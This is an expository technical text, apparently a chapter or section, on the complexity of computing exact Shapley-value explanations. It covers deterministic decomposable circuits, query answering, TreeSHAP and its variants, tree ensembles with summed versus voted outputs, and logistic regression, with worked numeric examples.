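*When is Shapley Value Computation a Matter of Counting?* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2023) avoids the change of query for several large classes of queries. It shows that a solver for the Shapley values of one fixed query in these classes can be used to count, for that same query, the sets of rows of a given size that make its answer yes. This result gives new dichotomies, including one for ORs of connected join queries that mention no specific constants. When the paper was written, it was still a conjecture that every OR of join queries is either easy or #P-hard to explain, although the corresponding dichotomy for computing the probability of a yes was already a theorem.

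## How are exact values computed quickly on Boolean circuits?

When features are independent, exact Shapley values can be computed quickly for any model whose average output can be computed quickly. The best-studied Boolean models of this kind are deterministic and decomposable circuits. On these circuits, Arenas and colleagues compute the Shapley values directly, working through the gates from the features up to the output, instead of collecting many averages and solving linear equations.

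A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates whose inputs are the features and the constants 0 and 1. One gate gives the model's output. Unlike a formula, a circuit can feed the result of one gate into several others, so a repeated subexpression needs to appear only once. The size |C| of a circuit C is its number of wires.

### Adding at OR gates and multiplying at AND gates

Suppose we try to compute the average of the loan rule x1 AND (x2 OR x3) gate by gate, with fair coin tosses as features. The AND gate's two inputs depend on different features, so they are independent, and the probability that both are 1 is the product of their probabilities. At the OR gate, however, adding the probabilities gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 instead of the correct 3/4, because the sum counts the case x2 = x3 = 1 twice.

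Rewriting the OR as x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3) solves the problem. This circuit computes the same function, but its two branches are never both 1, because one requires x2 = 1 and the other requires x2 = 0. Their probabilities, 1/2 and 1/4, therefore add up to the correct 3/4. Multiplying by 1/2 for x1 gives 3/8, the average of the whole rule.

The rewritten circuit has two properties that make this work:

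- An OR gate is deterministic if no instance makes two of its inputs 1 at the same time.
- An AND gate is decomposable if no feature occurs below two of its inputs.

A circuit is deterministic if all its OR gates are, and decomposable if all its AND gates are. Since a NOT gate turns a probability p into 1 − p, one pass from the bottom to the top of such a circuit computes its average in time linear in |C|. Multiplying probabilities fails when an AND gate is not decomposable. For example, the AND gate in (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3) has two inputs that are each 1 with probability 3/4. The product is 9/16, but the gate outputs 1 with probability 5/8, because x1 = 1 makes both inputs 1.

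Decomposability is easy to check by following the wires. Determinism is harder to check because it depends on what the subcircuits compute, and deciding whether two of them can both output 1 on the same input is a satisfiability problem. Programs that build these circuits usually guarantee determinism by branching on a feature, as the example does with x2.

### Decision trees and their relatives

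A decision tree node that tests x and goes to subtree L if x = 0 and R if x = 1 can be written as the circuit (NOT x AND L) OR (x AND R). The OR gate is deterministic because its two inputs require opposite values of x, so they can't both be true. The AND gates are decomposable as long as no path tests the same feature twice. This translation takes linear time.

It also works for binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge again. A free binary decision diagram (FBDD) tests each feature at most once on any path, while an ordered one (OBDD) also tests them in the same order on every path. Another common form is the d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form), a deterministic and decomposable circuit whose NOT gates apply only to features.

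Merging branches can make a diagram much smaller than the equivalent tree. For example, the parity function is 1 when an odd number of features equal 1. A decision tree for it must test every feature on every path, so with 30 features it has more than a billion leaves. An OBDD needs only 59 nodes, with at most two per feature, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count. General deterministic and decomposable circuits can be exponentially smaller even than FBDDs, so the result of Arenas and colleagues covers far more than decision trees.

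### The algorithm

Let e(x) be the value of feature x in the instance, and p(x) the probability that x equals 1. To score x, the algorithm works with two versions of the circuit: C1, with x replaced by the constant 1, and C0, with x replaced by 0. Both are still deterministic and decomposable. Grouping the coalitions by size, as in the interpolation proof, gives

φ(x) = (e(x) − p(x)) · Σ w_k · (γ_k − δ_k)

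where k runs from 0 to n − 1. Here γ_k is the sum, over all coalitions of k other features, of the average output of C1 when those features have their values in the instance, and δ_k is the same sum for C0. The factor in front is 1 − p(x) if x is 1 in the instance and −p(x) if it is 0.

The remaining task is to find the sums γ_k and δ_k. The algorithm computes sums of this kind for every gate. A gate with m features below it gets a vector of m + 1 numbers, (α_0, …, α_m), where α_k adds up the gate's average output over all coalitions of k of those m features. The rules are as follows, with binom(m, k) for the number of such coalitions:

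- Constant a: the vector is (a).
- Feature y: the vector is (p(y), e(y)), because the average is p(y) when y is unknown and e(y) when it is known.
- NOT gate: α_k is binom(m, k) minus entry k of the input's vector, because each of the binom(m, k) averages turns into 1 minus itself.
- OR gate: add the vectors of the two inputs entry by entry. Determinism makes the gate's output equal to the sum of its inputs.
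- AND gate: α_k is the sum, over all i, of entry i of one input's vector times entry k − i of the other's. Decomposability means that each coalition splits in exactly one way into features below one input and features below the other, and that the two averages multiply.

A gate with more than two inputs first has to become a chain of two-input gates.

The OR rule has one more requirement. The circuit must be smooth, meaning that the inputs of each OR gate have the same features below them. In x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3), the left branch has the vector (1/2, 1) and the right branch has (1/4, 1/2, 0). Adding them as they stand would give (3/4, 3/2, 0), which can't be right, because the output is certain to be 1 when both features are known to be 1. The remedy is to replace x2 on the left by x2 AND (x3 OR NOT x3). The new part is always 1, so the function stays the same, but now both branches contain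 both features. For the instance (1,1), the full calculation is:

| Gate | Calculation | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | feature | (1/2, 1) |
| x3 OR NOT x3 | always 1 | (1, 1) |
| left branch | AND of the two above | (1/2, 3/2, 1) |
| NOT x2 | (1, 1) − (1/2, 1) | (1/2, 0) |
| x3 | feature | (1/2, 1) |
| right branch | AND of the two above | (1/4, 1/2, 0) |
| output | left plus right | (3/4, 2, 1) |

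The middle entry of the left branch, for instance, is 1/2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3/2.

This circuit is what remains of the loan rule when x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, the rule always outputs 0, so every δ_k is 0. Weighting the entries by coalition size and multiplying by 1 − p(x1) = 1/2 again gives x1 a score of 11/24. The circuit treats x2 and x3 differently, although the rule does not. Both features still score 1/12, because γ is (1/2, 3/2, 1) and δ is (1/4, 1, 1) for each.

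The vector (3/4, 2, 1) lists the coefficients of 3/4 + 2z + z², a polynomial that appeared in the interpolation proof. Every other vector in the algorithm also lists the coefficients of a polynomial. The AND rule multiplies these polynomials, and smoothing multiplies a branch's polynomial by 1 + z for each feature it adds. The direct algorithm stores the coefficients throughout, so it doesn't need to recover them by interpolation.

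Arenas and colleagues give an example in which one feature of the instance is 0. A conference accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or offers both a new framework and nice applications. Each of these four features is independently present with probability 1/2, and the paper being explained has all of them except the deep result. The scores are 23/64 for following the guidelines, 15/64 each for the framework and the applications, and −9/64 for the missing result. They add up to 11/16, which is the output for this paper, 1, minus the average output, 5/16.

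#### Running time

An AND gate combines two vectors of at most n numbers each, which takes at most n² multiplications. Smoothing can make the circuit up to n times larger, so Arenas and colleagues leave it out of their final version. The part that smoothing would add always evaluates to 1, so its vector is a row of binomial coefficients, and the algorithm can multiply by that row at the OR gate instead of building the part. One score then takes O(|C| · n²) arithmetic operations, and all n scores take O(|C| · n³).

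These bounds count each addition or multiplication as one step, but the fractions get longer as the computation moves up the circuit. For the closely related expected Shapley values, Karmakar and colleagues show that the numbers have roughly b · n bits if the given probabilities have b bits. This multiplies the running time by about b · n, but the total remains polynomial.

#### Features with more than two values

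The algorithm extends to features with any finite number of values. The circuit then has inputs such as "occupation = nurse" in place of the feature itself. If half of all applicants are nurses and the applicant being explained is one, this input gets the vector (1/2, 1). If 3/10 of applicants are drivers, the input "occupation = driver" gets (3/10, 0), with a 0 because it is false for this applicant. The rules for AND, OR and NOT stay the same.

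To score the occupation itself, the algorithm fixes it at each possible value. It then subtracts the probability-weighted average of the resulting vectors from the vector for the applicant's actual value. The model's output must still be 0 or 1.

### Why both properties are necessary

A DNF formula (an OR of ANDs) is a decomposable circuit, because no term needs to contain the same variable twice. It is generally not deterministic. The loan rule, written as (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), has two terms with probability 1/4 each. Its average is 3/8 rather than 1/2, because the instance (1,1,1) satisfies both terms. Here one can subtract the overlap of 1/8, but with many terms there can be exponentially many overlaps.

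Computing Shapley values is #P-hard for monotone 2CNF formulas with fair coin tosses as features, and a short reduction extends this result to monotone DNF formulas with two variables per term. The negation of a monotone 2CNF formula is an OR of terms with two negated variables each. Swapping the names of 0 and 1 removes the negations and does not affect a fair coin. Since NOT F equals 1 − F, linearity implies that negating the formula only changes the sign of each score. A solver for these DNF formulas would therefore also compute the scores for monotone 2CNF formulas. The problem is #P-hard even though finding a satisfying assignment of a DNF formula is trivial, since any term without a contradiction provides one.

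A CNF formula can be converted into a deterministic circuit that is only slightly larger, but this circuit is usually not decomposable. The conversion writes each clause as y1 OR (NOT y1 AND (y2 OR …)), a rewriting that Kara and colleagues use for their OR-substitutions. Decomposability fails at the AND gate that joins the clauses, because different clauses usually share variables.

Arenas and colleagues prove both hardness results with a more general argument. By De Morgan's laws, a AND b equals NOT (NOT a OR NOT b), so one can remove all the AND gates from any circuit in linear time. A circuit without AND gates is decomposable for the trivial reason that it has no gate that could violate the condition. In the same way, removing all the OR gates makes any circuit deterministic. Either property on its own is therefore no restriction at all, and computing Shapley values is as hard as for arbitrary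 circuits, which is #P-hard even when every feature is a fair coin toss. (Even approximating the scores is hard for DNF formulas.)

Shapley values are hard to compute for a DNF formula because OR joins its terms. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) considers formulas that add weighted terms instead, and computes the Shapley values of all their variables in a single linear-time pass. Because Shapley values are linear, each term can be treated as a separate game. The sum (x1 AND x2) + (x1 AND x3) is a different model from the loan rule, since it outputs 2 on (1,1,1). But if the terms are mutually exclusive, the sum equals the OR, so the same method works for the DNF formula.

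### Other tractable models

Despite these hardness results, some models outside the class of deterministic and decomposable circuits are also tractable. Linear regression, for example, is tractable and is not Boolean. A formula can also lack one of the two properties and still be equivalent to a small circuit that has both. Karmakar and colleagues give the example (A AND a) OR (C AND c), whose two terms can be true at once. The terms share no variables, so every AND gate is decomposable in the equivalent circuit NOT (NOT (A AND a) AND NOT (C AND c)).

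The same trick solves an example from databases, which Deutch, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering*, work out by listing coalitions. A table contains eight flights, and the query asks whether one can get from the United States to France with at most one connection. Flight a1 is direct. One can also take a2 or a3 to London and continue with a4 or a5, or fly via Munich with a6 and a7. Flight a8, from London to Munich, is useless. The answer is yes exactly when

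a1 OR ((a2 OR a3) AND (a4 OR a5)) OR (a6 AND a7)

A flight outside the coalition counts as missing, so every probability is 0 and each flight has the vector (0, 1). The vectors now count coalitions. Flight a1 adds 1 to each coalition that contains no other route, and 0 to the rest. Among the four London flights, the coalitions without a route have the polynomial (1 + z)⁴ − (2z + z²)² = 1 + 4z + 2z². The two Munich flights contribute 1 + 2z, and a8 contributes 1 + z. The product is

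1 + 7z + 16z² + 14z³ + 4z⁴

so a1 makes a difference to 42 of the 128 coalitions. Weighting them by size gives a1 a Shapley value of 43/105, or about 0.41, in agreement with Deutch and colleagues.

CNF formulas of bounded treewidth are another tractable class. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and n − 1 for a graph with n nodes and an edge between every pair. The graph of a CNF formula has a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. For instance, (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x3 OR x4), continued up to x_n, has a path as its graph, so its treewidth is 1. Its clauses share variables, but if one tests the variables in order, only the value of the last variable tested affects the remaining clauses, so an OBDD with a few nodes per variable is enough.

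Van den Broeck and colleagues include these formulas among their tractable cases because the formulas convert efficiently into OBDDs. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) extends the idea to circuits, showing how to convert those of bounded treewidth into d-DNNFs in time linear in their size and exponential only in the treewidth.

High treewidth doesn't imply hardness either. A single clause with n variables has treewidth n − 1 but is easy. It is a β-acyclic formula, meaning that no subset of its clauses forms a cycle. Kara and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for monotone β-acyclic formulas under the baseline value function. According to *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024), the database queries that can be handled through such circuits all have easily computed probabilities, but it is not known whether the converse holds, so circuits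 may not account for every tractable query.

### Comparison with interpolation

On a circuit, where each average takes time linear in |C|, the interpolation method needs O(|C| · n + n³) operations per score, compared with O(|C| · n²) for the direct algorithm. With 10,000 wires and 30 features, and ignoring constant factors, the bounds are about 330,000 and 9 million. The larger figure is pessimistic, since gates near the bottom of the circuit have short vectors. Still, these bounds give no reason to expect the direct algorithm to need fewer operations. (*The Shapley Value in Database Management* credits the circuit method with a polynomial of slightly lower degree in the database setting.)

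Karmakar and colleagues had proved their own equivalence by repeated interpolation, but they still wrote a direct algorithm for circuits because it is easier to implement than a chain of reductions with matrix inversions. The direct algorithm is also less sensitive to rounding. Interpolation requires solving Vandermonde systems, which magnify small errors, so it is safest with exact fractions. On a d-DNNF, the direct algorithm only adds and multiplies nonnegative numbers until it subtracts δ_k from γ_k.

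### What compiling a model can cost

Most models do not come as deterministic and decomposable circuits. The field of knowledge compilation studies how to convert Boolean functions into forms that make later questions easy to answer. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares these forms by how compact they are and which questions can be answered in polynomial time. Compactness and ease of answering questions conflict. For example, OBDDs can be much larger than d-DNNFs, but they make it easy to check whether two functions are equal. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) still describes d-DNNF as a central form because it balances the two goals.

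Compiling a model into a circuit is worthwhile when there are many predictions to explain, because the circuit depends only on the model and can be reused for every instance and every product distribution. Researchers have compiled binary neural networks this way.

But compilation cannot always be fast. Computing the average of a compiled circuit takes linear time, so a polynomial-time compiler for CNF formulas would let us count their satisfying assignments in polynomial time. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) also constructs CNF formulas from expander graphs, which are sparse but highly connected, and proves that every equivalent DNNF has exponential size. A DNNF is a d-DNNF without the requirement of determinism, so the bound also applies to d-DNNFs. It does not cover deterministic, decomposable circuits with NOT gates above the inputs, and it is unknown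 whether those can be exponentially smaller than d-DNNFs.

Low modular pathwidth helps less than low treewidth. Modular pathwidth measures how close a formula's graph is to a path after nodes with the same neighbours are merged. *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016) shows that, for each modular pathwidth k, some formulas of size n require a DNNF of size at least n^(ck), where c > 0 is a constant. For treewidth, the power of n stays fixed as the width grows.

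Deutch and colleagues measured how often compilation succeeds in practice. They ran 40 queries on two benchmark databases, IMDB (films) and TPC-H (business orders), which produced 95,803 answers to explain. Existing compilers accept only CNF formulas, so they first converted the formula behind each answer to CNF, which introduces auxiliary variables. They then compiled it into a d-DNNF with the program c2d, removed the auxiliary variables in linear time and ran the gate-by-gate algorithm. They limited each of the two main steps to one hour.

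This worked for 99.96% of the IMDB answers and 84.43% of the TPC-H answers, usually within 2.5 seconds. Only 4 of the 40 queries were hierarchical, so the method often succeeded where theory gives no guarantee. All 63 compiler failures were due to lack of memory, even though the machine had a terabyte. Two of the TPC-H queries failed for every answer. Computing the scores sometimes took longer than compilation. For one TPC-H query, it took 156 seconds, while compilation took 1.2. The formulas came from database queries, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work on trained classifiers.

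For the hard cases, Deutch and colleagues suggest a heuristic that ranks the rows of the database without computing their Shapley values. It adds up the clauses of the CNF formula instead of joining them with AND, so each clause becomes a separate game that is easy to solve. The resulting order was usually close to the correct one, but this is not guaranteed. In the flight example, the heuristic gives the direct flight a score of 0, although that flight has the highest Shapley value.

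## Which tree models can be explained exactly?

A decision tree is already a circuit of the tractable kind, so it needs no compiling. The trees that people train differ a little from the Boolean ones above. They compare numbers with thresholds, often test the same feature twice on one path, and have a number at each leaf instead of 0 or 1. They are also usually combined, often by the hundreds, into a random forest or a boosted model. Computing exact scores stays easy if the model adds up the trees' outputs, but becomes #P-hard if the trees vote on a class.

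### One tree with independent features

Suppose a tree rates loan applicants from 0 to 10. It first splits on income, and applicants with an income below 30,000 get a rating of 1. It then splits the rest on debts, and the rating is 9 for debts below 10,000 and 5 otherwise. Half of all applicants have an income of at least 30,000, three quarters have debts below 10,000, and the two features are independent.

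Every applicant ends up at exactly one leaf, so the paths to the leaves exclude each other. As Van den Broeck and colleagues note, the average output is therefore a sum over the leaves, in which each leaf contributes its value times the probability of reaching it. Independence makes that probability a product with one factor per feature:

E[F] = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 3/4 · 9 + 1/2 · 1/4 · 5 = 4.5

If a path tests a feature more than once, we merge the tests. For example, "income at least 30,000" and "income below 50,000" become a single range with a single probability.

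Fixing the features in a coalition changes only the factors. The factor of a known feature is 1 if its value in the instance lies in the range for that leaf, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 20,000, the rating is 5. The coalition values are 4.5 when nothing is known, 8 when only the income is known and 3 when only the debts are known. The Shapley values are therefore 2.75 for income and −2.25 for debts. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the rating of 5 and the value of 4.5 when nothing is known.

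Shapley values are linear, so in a larger tree we can treat each leaf as a separate game and multiply its factors as polynomials, as at an AND gate. Features that don't occur on the path to a leaf have no effect on that leaf's game, so the degree of the polynomial is at most the depth of the tree, however many features the dataset has.

### The formula for one reference input

Under the baseline value function there is a closed formula for each leaf. Let x be the instance and r the reference input. Each feature on the path to a leaf falls into one of four cases:

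- Both x and r pass the feature's tests. The feature makes no difference to this leaf.
- Only x passes. A coalition reaches the leaf only if it contains the feature.
- Only r passes. A coalition reaches the leaf only if it leaves the feature out.
- Neither passes. No coalition reaches the leaf, so it contributes nothing.

Let a be the number of features for which only x passes, b the number for which only r passes, and c the leaf's value. In this leaf's game, a coalition has value c if it contains all of the a features and none of the b features, and value 0 otherwise.

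Now let the features arrive in random order. If we delete the irrelevant ones from the order, the other a + b are still in random order, so only their (a + b)! orders matter. (In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove this step by pairing coalitions that differ only in an irrelevant feature.) One of the a features adds c if it arrives after the other a − 1 and before all b. This happens in (a − 1)! · b! orders, so the feature gets

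c · (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

One of the b features removes c if it arrives after all a and before the other b − 1. It gets

−c · a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

The score of a feature for the whole tree is the sum of its shares over all leaves. For the same applicant, and a reference applicant with an income of 20,000 and debts of 5,000, the calculation is:

| Leaf | Value | a | b | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
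| low income | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| high income, low debts | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9/2 | −9/2 |
| high income, high debts | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| total | | | | 6 | −2 |

The scores add up to 4, the difference between the ratings 5 and 1. The two possible orders give the same scores. Adding income first raises the rating from 1 to 9, and adding the debts then lowers it to 5. Adding the debts first leaves the rating at 1, and adding income then raises it to 5.

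Neither applicant reaches the leaf with value 9, yet it moves 4.5 points of credit from debts to income. Whenever a and b are both positive, a leaf's positive and negative shares cancel, so the leaf shifts credit between features without changing the total. The explanation therefore depends on the tree's outputs for mixtures of the two applicants, including mixtures that may never occur in real data.

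*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* turns each leaf into a weighted term of an equivalent formula. Here the middle leaf becomes 9 · (income AND NOT debts), where a variable is true if its feature is in the coalition.

### Averaging over a background dataset

A single reference applicant is an arbitrary choice, so people usually supply a background dataset. The interventional value function for the empirical distribution is the average of the baseline value functions for its rows, so by linearity each feature's score is the average of its scores against the individual rows. Suppose we add a second reference applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 5,000, whom the tree rates 9. Against this applicant, income scores 0 and debts score −4. Averaged over both references, income scores 3 and debts score −3. Both features matter, but their scores sum to 0 because the rating of 5 is the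 average of the reference ratings, 1 and 9.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) give an algorithm for this case in *Explainable AI for Trees*, the preprint of the 2020 paper on tree explanations. It traverses the tree once per background row and passes the leaves' positive and negative shares upwards, so each node requires constant work. With R rows, T trees and at most L leaves per tree, one explanation takes O(TRL) time. Their experiments used 200 rows. One line of the printed pseudocode skips every leaf with a = 0, which appears to be a mistake because it would give income a score of 7 instead of 6 on the example tree and violate efficiency. The paper did not prove the algorithm correct, but Laberge and Pequignot gave a detailed proof three years later.

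Explaining n predictions against m background rows this way takes time proportional to m · n, which *WOODELF-HD* (2026) describes as the main drawback of the widely used shap package. Newer algorithms take time that grows with m + n instead. One way to achieve this is to record, for each row and leaf, which tests on the path the row passes. Rows with the same pattern make the same contribution at that leaf, so it is enough to count the rows with each pattern. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* reports a run with 3 million predictions, 5 million background rows and 127 features that took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. Deep trees are harder because a path with D tests allows up to 2^D patterns, and *WOODELF-HD* is designed for such trees.

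### What TreeSHAP computes

The best-known tree algorithm, TreeSHAP, doesn't need a background dataset. Lundberg and colleagues presented it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) as an exact polynomial-time method for scores based on conditional expectations. Van den Broeck and colleagues found this claim to be wrong.

The algorithm finds the value of a coalition by walking down the tree from the root. If a node tests a feature in the coalition, the algorithm takes the branch that matches the instance's value. Otherwise it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of the node's training rows that took it.

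Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with six training rows and two features. The rows are (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice, and the tree tests x1 before x2. Suppose we know only that x2 = 0. Three rows match, and two of them have x1 = 0, so the conditional average is

2/3 · F(0,0) + 1/3 · F(1,0)

However, the algorithm starts at the test on x1, where the six rows split evenly. It returns 1/2 · F(0,0) + 1/2 · F(1,0) because it doesn't account for x2 = 0 making x1 = 0 more likely.

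Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional scores are #P-hard to compute for empirical distributions. The same is true for distributions given by a tree, because a tree can store any dataset of zeros and ones by testing all the features in order and keeping each row's share of the data at a leaf. The researchers point out that this tree is at most about twice as large as the dataset, so an efficient method for every tree distribution would also work for every empirical distribution.

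#### Neither conditional nor interventional

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) cites later work that describes TreeSHAP as an implementation of the interventional value function. This is correct for the version that uses a background dataset. The original version, now called path-dependent, combines the interventional and conditional value functions. In the six-row example, it gives the interventional value when only x2 is known. When only x1 = 0 is known, it follows the branch for x1 = 0, where the rows split two to one, and gives the conditional value.

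The scores can therefore depend on the order of the tests. One example is the model x1 AND x2 with the same six rows, where the instance to explain is (1,1). The empty coalition has value 1/3 in every version, and the full coalition has value 1.

| Value function | v({x1}) | v({x2}) | φ(x1) | φ(x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conditional | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| interventional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
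| path-dependent, x1 tested first | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| path-dependent, x2 tested first | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |

The two features play the same role in the model and in the data, but the path-dependent version gives more credit to whichever one the tree tests first. Lundberg and colleagues had criticised an older heuristic for this kind of fault, because it gave the features of an AND unequal credit depending on their depth in the tree. If the features are independent in the training data, the shares at each branch equal the true probabilities, so all the versions agree and their own method avoids the problem. Some of the bias remains when the features are dependent.

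The path-dependent scores are still exact Shapley values, and Lundberg and colleagues checked them against brute force on thousands of random models. But the game behind these scores depends on the tree's layout as well as the function it computes. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* acknowledges that equivalent trees can receive different explanations, but says the path-dependent version is the most widely used in practice because it is fast.

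#### Running times

*QuadraSHAP* writes the path-dependent value function as a sum over leaves, where each leaf's term is a product of one factor per feature. This is the same structure as for independent features, but with shares of training rows instead of probabilities. TreeSHAP updates the resulting polynomial as it descends the tree, multiplying in a factor at each test. At the leaf, it divides out each feature in turn to find that feature's score. A tree of depth D requires up to D divisions per leaf, each taking up to D steps, so the running time for an ensemble is O(TLD²).

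*Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one factor of D. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) notes that another 2022 paper, by Karczmarz and co-workers, contains an algorithm with the same bounds.

| Algorithm | Value function | Time for n predictions |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | path-dependent | O(n · TLD²) |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | path-dependent | O(TL · 2^D · D + n · TLD) |
| Linear TreeShap | path-dependent | O(n · TLD) |
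| TreeSHAP with m background rows | interventional | O(n · m · TL) |

Fast TreeSHAP v2 does part of the computation in advance, which saves time when the trees are shallow and there are many predictions to explain.

Lundberg and colleagues trained a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. It has 530 trees of depth at most 10, and the dataset has 2,185 features. Even if every tree had the maximum of 1,024 leaves, TLD² would be only about 54 million and TLD about 5 million, whereas the number of coalitions has more than 600 digits. The quadrature in *QuadraSHAP* depends only on the features along a path, so five points are enough for an exact result on this model, apart from rounding.

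### Adding outputs and counting votes

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) defines a tree ensemble for regression as a weighted sum of trees. Because Shapley values are linear in the model, the ensemble's Shapley values are the same weighted sum of the trees' values, so explaining 500 trees takes 500 times as long as explaining one. This holds for every value function for which single trees are tractable. Marzouk and colleagues show that these value functions include the baseline and interventional ones, even when the features follow a hidden Markov model.

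Computing exact SHAP scores is #P-hard for random forests that predict a class by majority vote, even if every feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Huang and Marques-Silva proved this in 2024 in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores*. Van den Broeck and colleagues had listed random forests among the tractable models because averages are linear. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes regression, since a majority vote does not add up the trees' outputs.

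Their reduction turns any CNF formula into a small forest. For each of the t clauses, it builds a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. It then adds t − 1 trees that always output 0. If all the clauses are true, 1 wins by t votes to t − 1. If any clause is false, 0 gets at least t votes and wins. The forest therefore computes the formula, and by the efficiency property, one can calculate the number of satisfying assignments from its Shapley scores.

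The loan rule x1 AND (x2 OR x3) has two clauses, so it becomes a forest of three trees. One outputs x1, one outputs x2 OR x3 and one always outputs 0. With fair coin tosses and the instance (1,1,1), the scores for the majority vote are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, as before. If we instead explain the share of trees that vote 1, each tree has weight 1/3 and linearity applies. The scores are then 1/6 for x1 and 1/24 each for x2 and x3, which add up to 2/3 − 5/12. Income gets four times as much credit as collateral, compared with five and a half times under the majority vote, so the two sets of scores are not proportional.

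The problem is hard even when the trees are shallow. Counting satisfying assignments is already #P-hard for monotone 2CNF formulas, and each clause of such a formula becomes a tree with only three leaves, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining the trees by vote. The result also covers weighted votes and boosted classifiers, because Huang and Marques-Silva show that both can reproduce a majority vote. For boosting, they copy each tree once per class, and each copy outputs 1 if the original tree votes for its class and 0 otherwise.

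#### Voting with a single reference input

Marzouk and colleagues show that exact Shapley values remain hard to compute with the baseline value function, even though efficiency then reveals only the difference between two outputs. Their reduction starts from a CNF formula with n variables and adds a feature, x_(n+1), that every clause tree also requires to be 1. Every feature is 1 in the instance and 0 in the reference input.

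Each coalition of the original n features then corresponds to one assignment of the formula's variables. The marginal contribution of x_(n+1) is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the score of x_(n+1) is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Even deciding whether a score is positive is therefore NP-hard. For the loan rule, the two satisfying assignments with two ones contribute 1/12 each and the assignment with three ones contributes 1/4, so the new feature scores 5/12.

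A single reference input is a background dataset with one row, so computing interventional scores with a background dataset is also NP-hard for ensembles whose trees vote. But the per-leaf formula computes these scores in polynomial time for ensembles whose tree outputs are summed.

### Which ensembles are tractable?

The same trained model can be on either side of the line, depending on which of its outputs one explains. A boosted classifier, for example, adds up its trees to get a raw score, converts the score to a probability and finally picks a class. With independent features, the cases are as follows:

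| Model | Output to explain | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| random forest for regression | average of the trees | polynomial time |
| random forest classifier | share of votes for one class | polynomial time |
| random forest classifier | predicted class | #P-hard |
| boosted regression model | sum of the trees | polynomial time |
| boosted classifier | raw score | polynomial time |
| boosted classifier | probability | #P-hard |
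| boosted classifier | predicted class | #P-hard |

The probability is hard to explain exactly because trees with a single test each can add up to any linear function of binary features, so the boosted classifiers include logistic regression. Lundberg and colleagues knew there was no simple exact method for explaining a nonlinear function of the summed output, such as the model's loss, and used an approximation. A single tree doesn't have this problem, because one can apply the function to the value at each leaf.

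A program that adds up scores tree by tree gives correct scores for the forest's summed output, but it would be wrong to present them as exact scores for the predicted class. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that existing implementations must be "necessarily problematic" for forests used in practice, which is too strong if it refers to the arithmetic.

A single tree stays tractable even when it predicts one of several classes. Huang and Marques-Silva make a copy of the tree for each class, compute the scores for whether the output is that class, and add them up, weighted by the classes' numeric labels. In their example, the output is class 1 if x1 = 1, and otherwise class 0 or class 2, depending on x2. For the instance (1,1), x1 scores −1/4, even though x1 = 1 puts the instance in class 1. The score is negative because the calculation counts class 2 as twice as much as class 1. If the scores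 are computed only for whether the output is class 1, x1 scores 1/2 and x2 scores 0.

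## Why are linear classifiers and neural networks hard to explain exactly?

Boosted classifiers become hard to explain once their raw score is turned into a probability, because logistic regression is then a special case. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. With independent features, the total is easy to explain exactly, but explaining the probability exactly is #P-hard, even if every feature is a fair coin toss.

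### One model, three outputs

We can write the loan rule x1 AND (x2 OR x3) as a linear classifier. Let

s = 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 5/2

The rule approves an application exactly when s is positive. A lender could ask for an explanation of the raw score s, the probability σ(s) or the decision. The table gives the Shapley values for the applicant (1,1,1), treating the features as fair coin tosses. It also includes the model with all weights multiplied by ten.

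| Output to explain | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw score s | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| probability σ(s) | 0.214 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| probability σ(10s) | 0.456 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| decision | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The first row comes from the formula for linear models, w_i · (x_i − E[x_i]), which works because x1 adds 1 to every coalition. This is no longer true with the sigmoid, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a feature's effect depends on how high the total already is. Here x1 adds 0.203 to the empty coalition and 0.220 to each of the others. With three features the difference is small and we can list the coalitions, but with many features there is no single contribution we can use for all of them.

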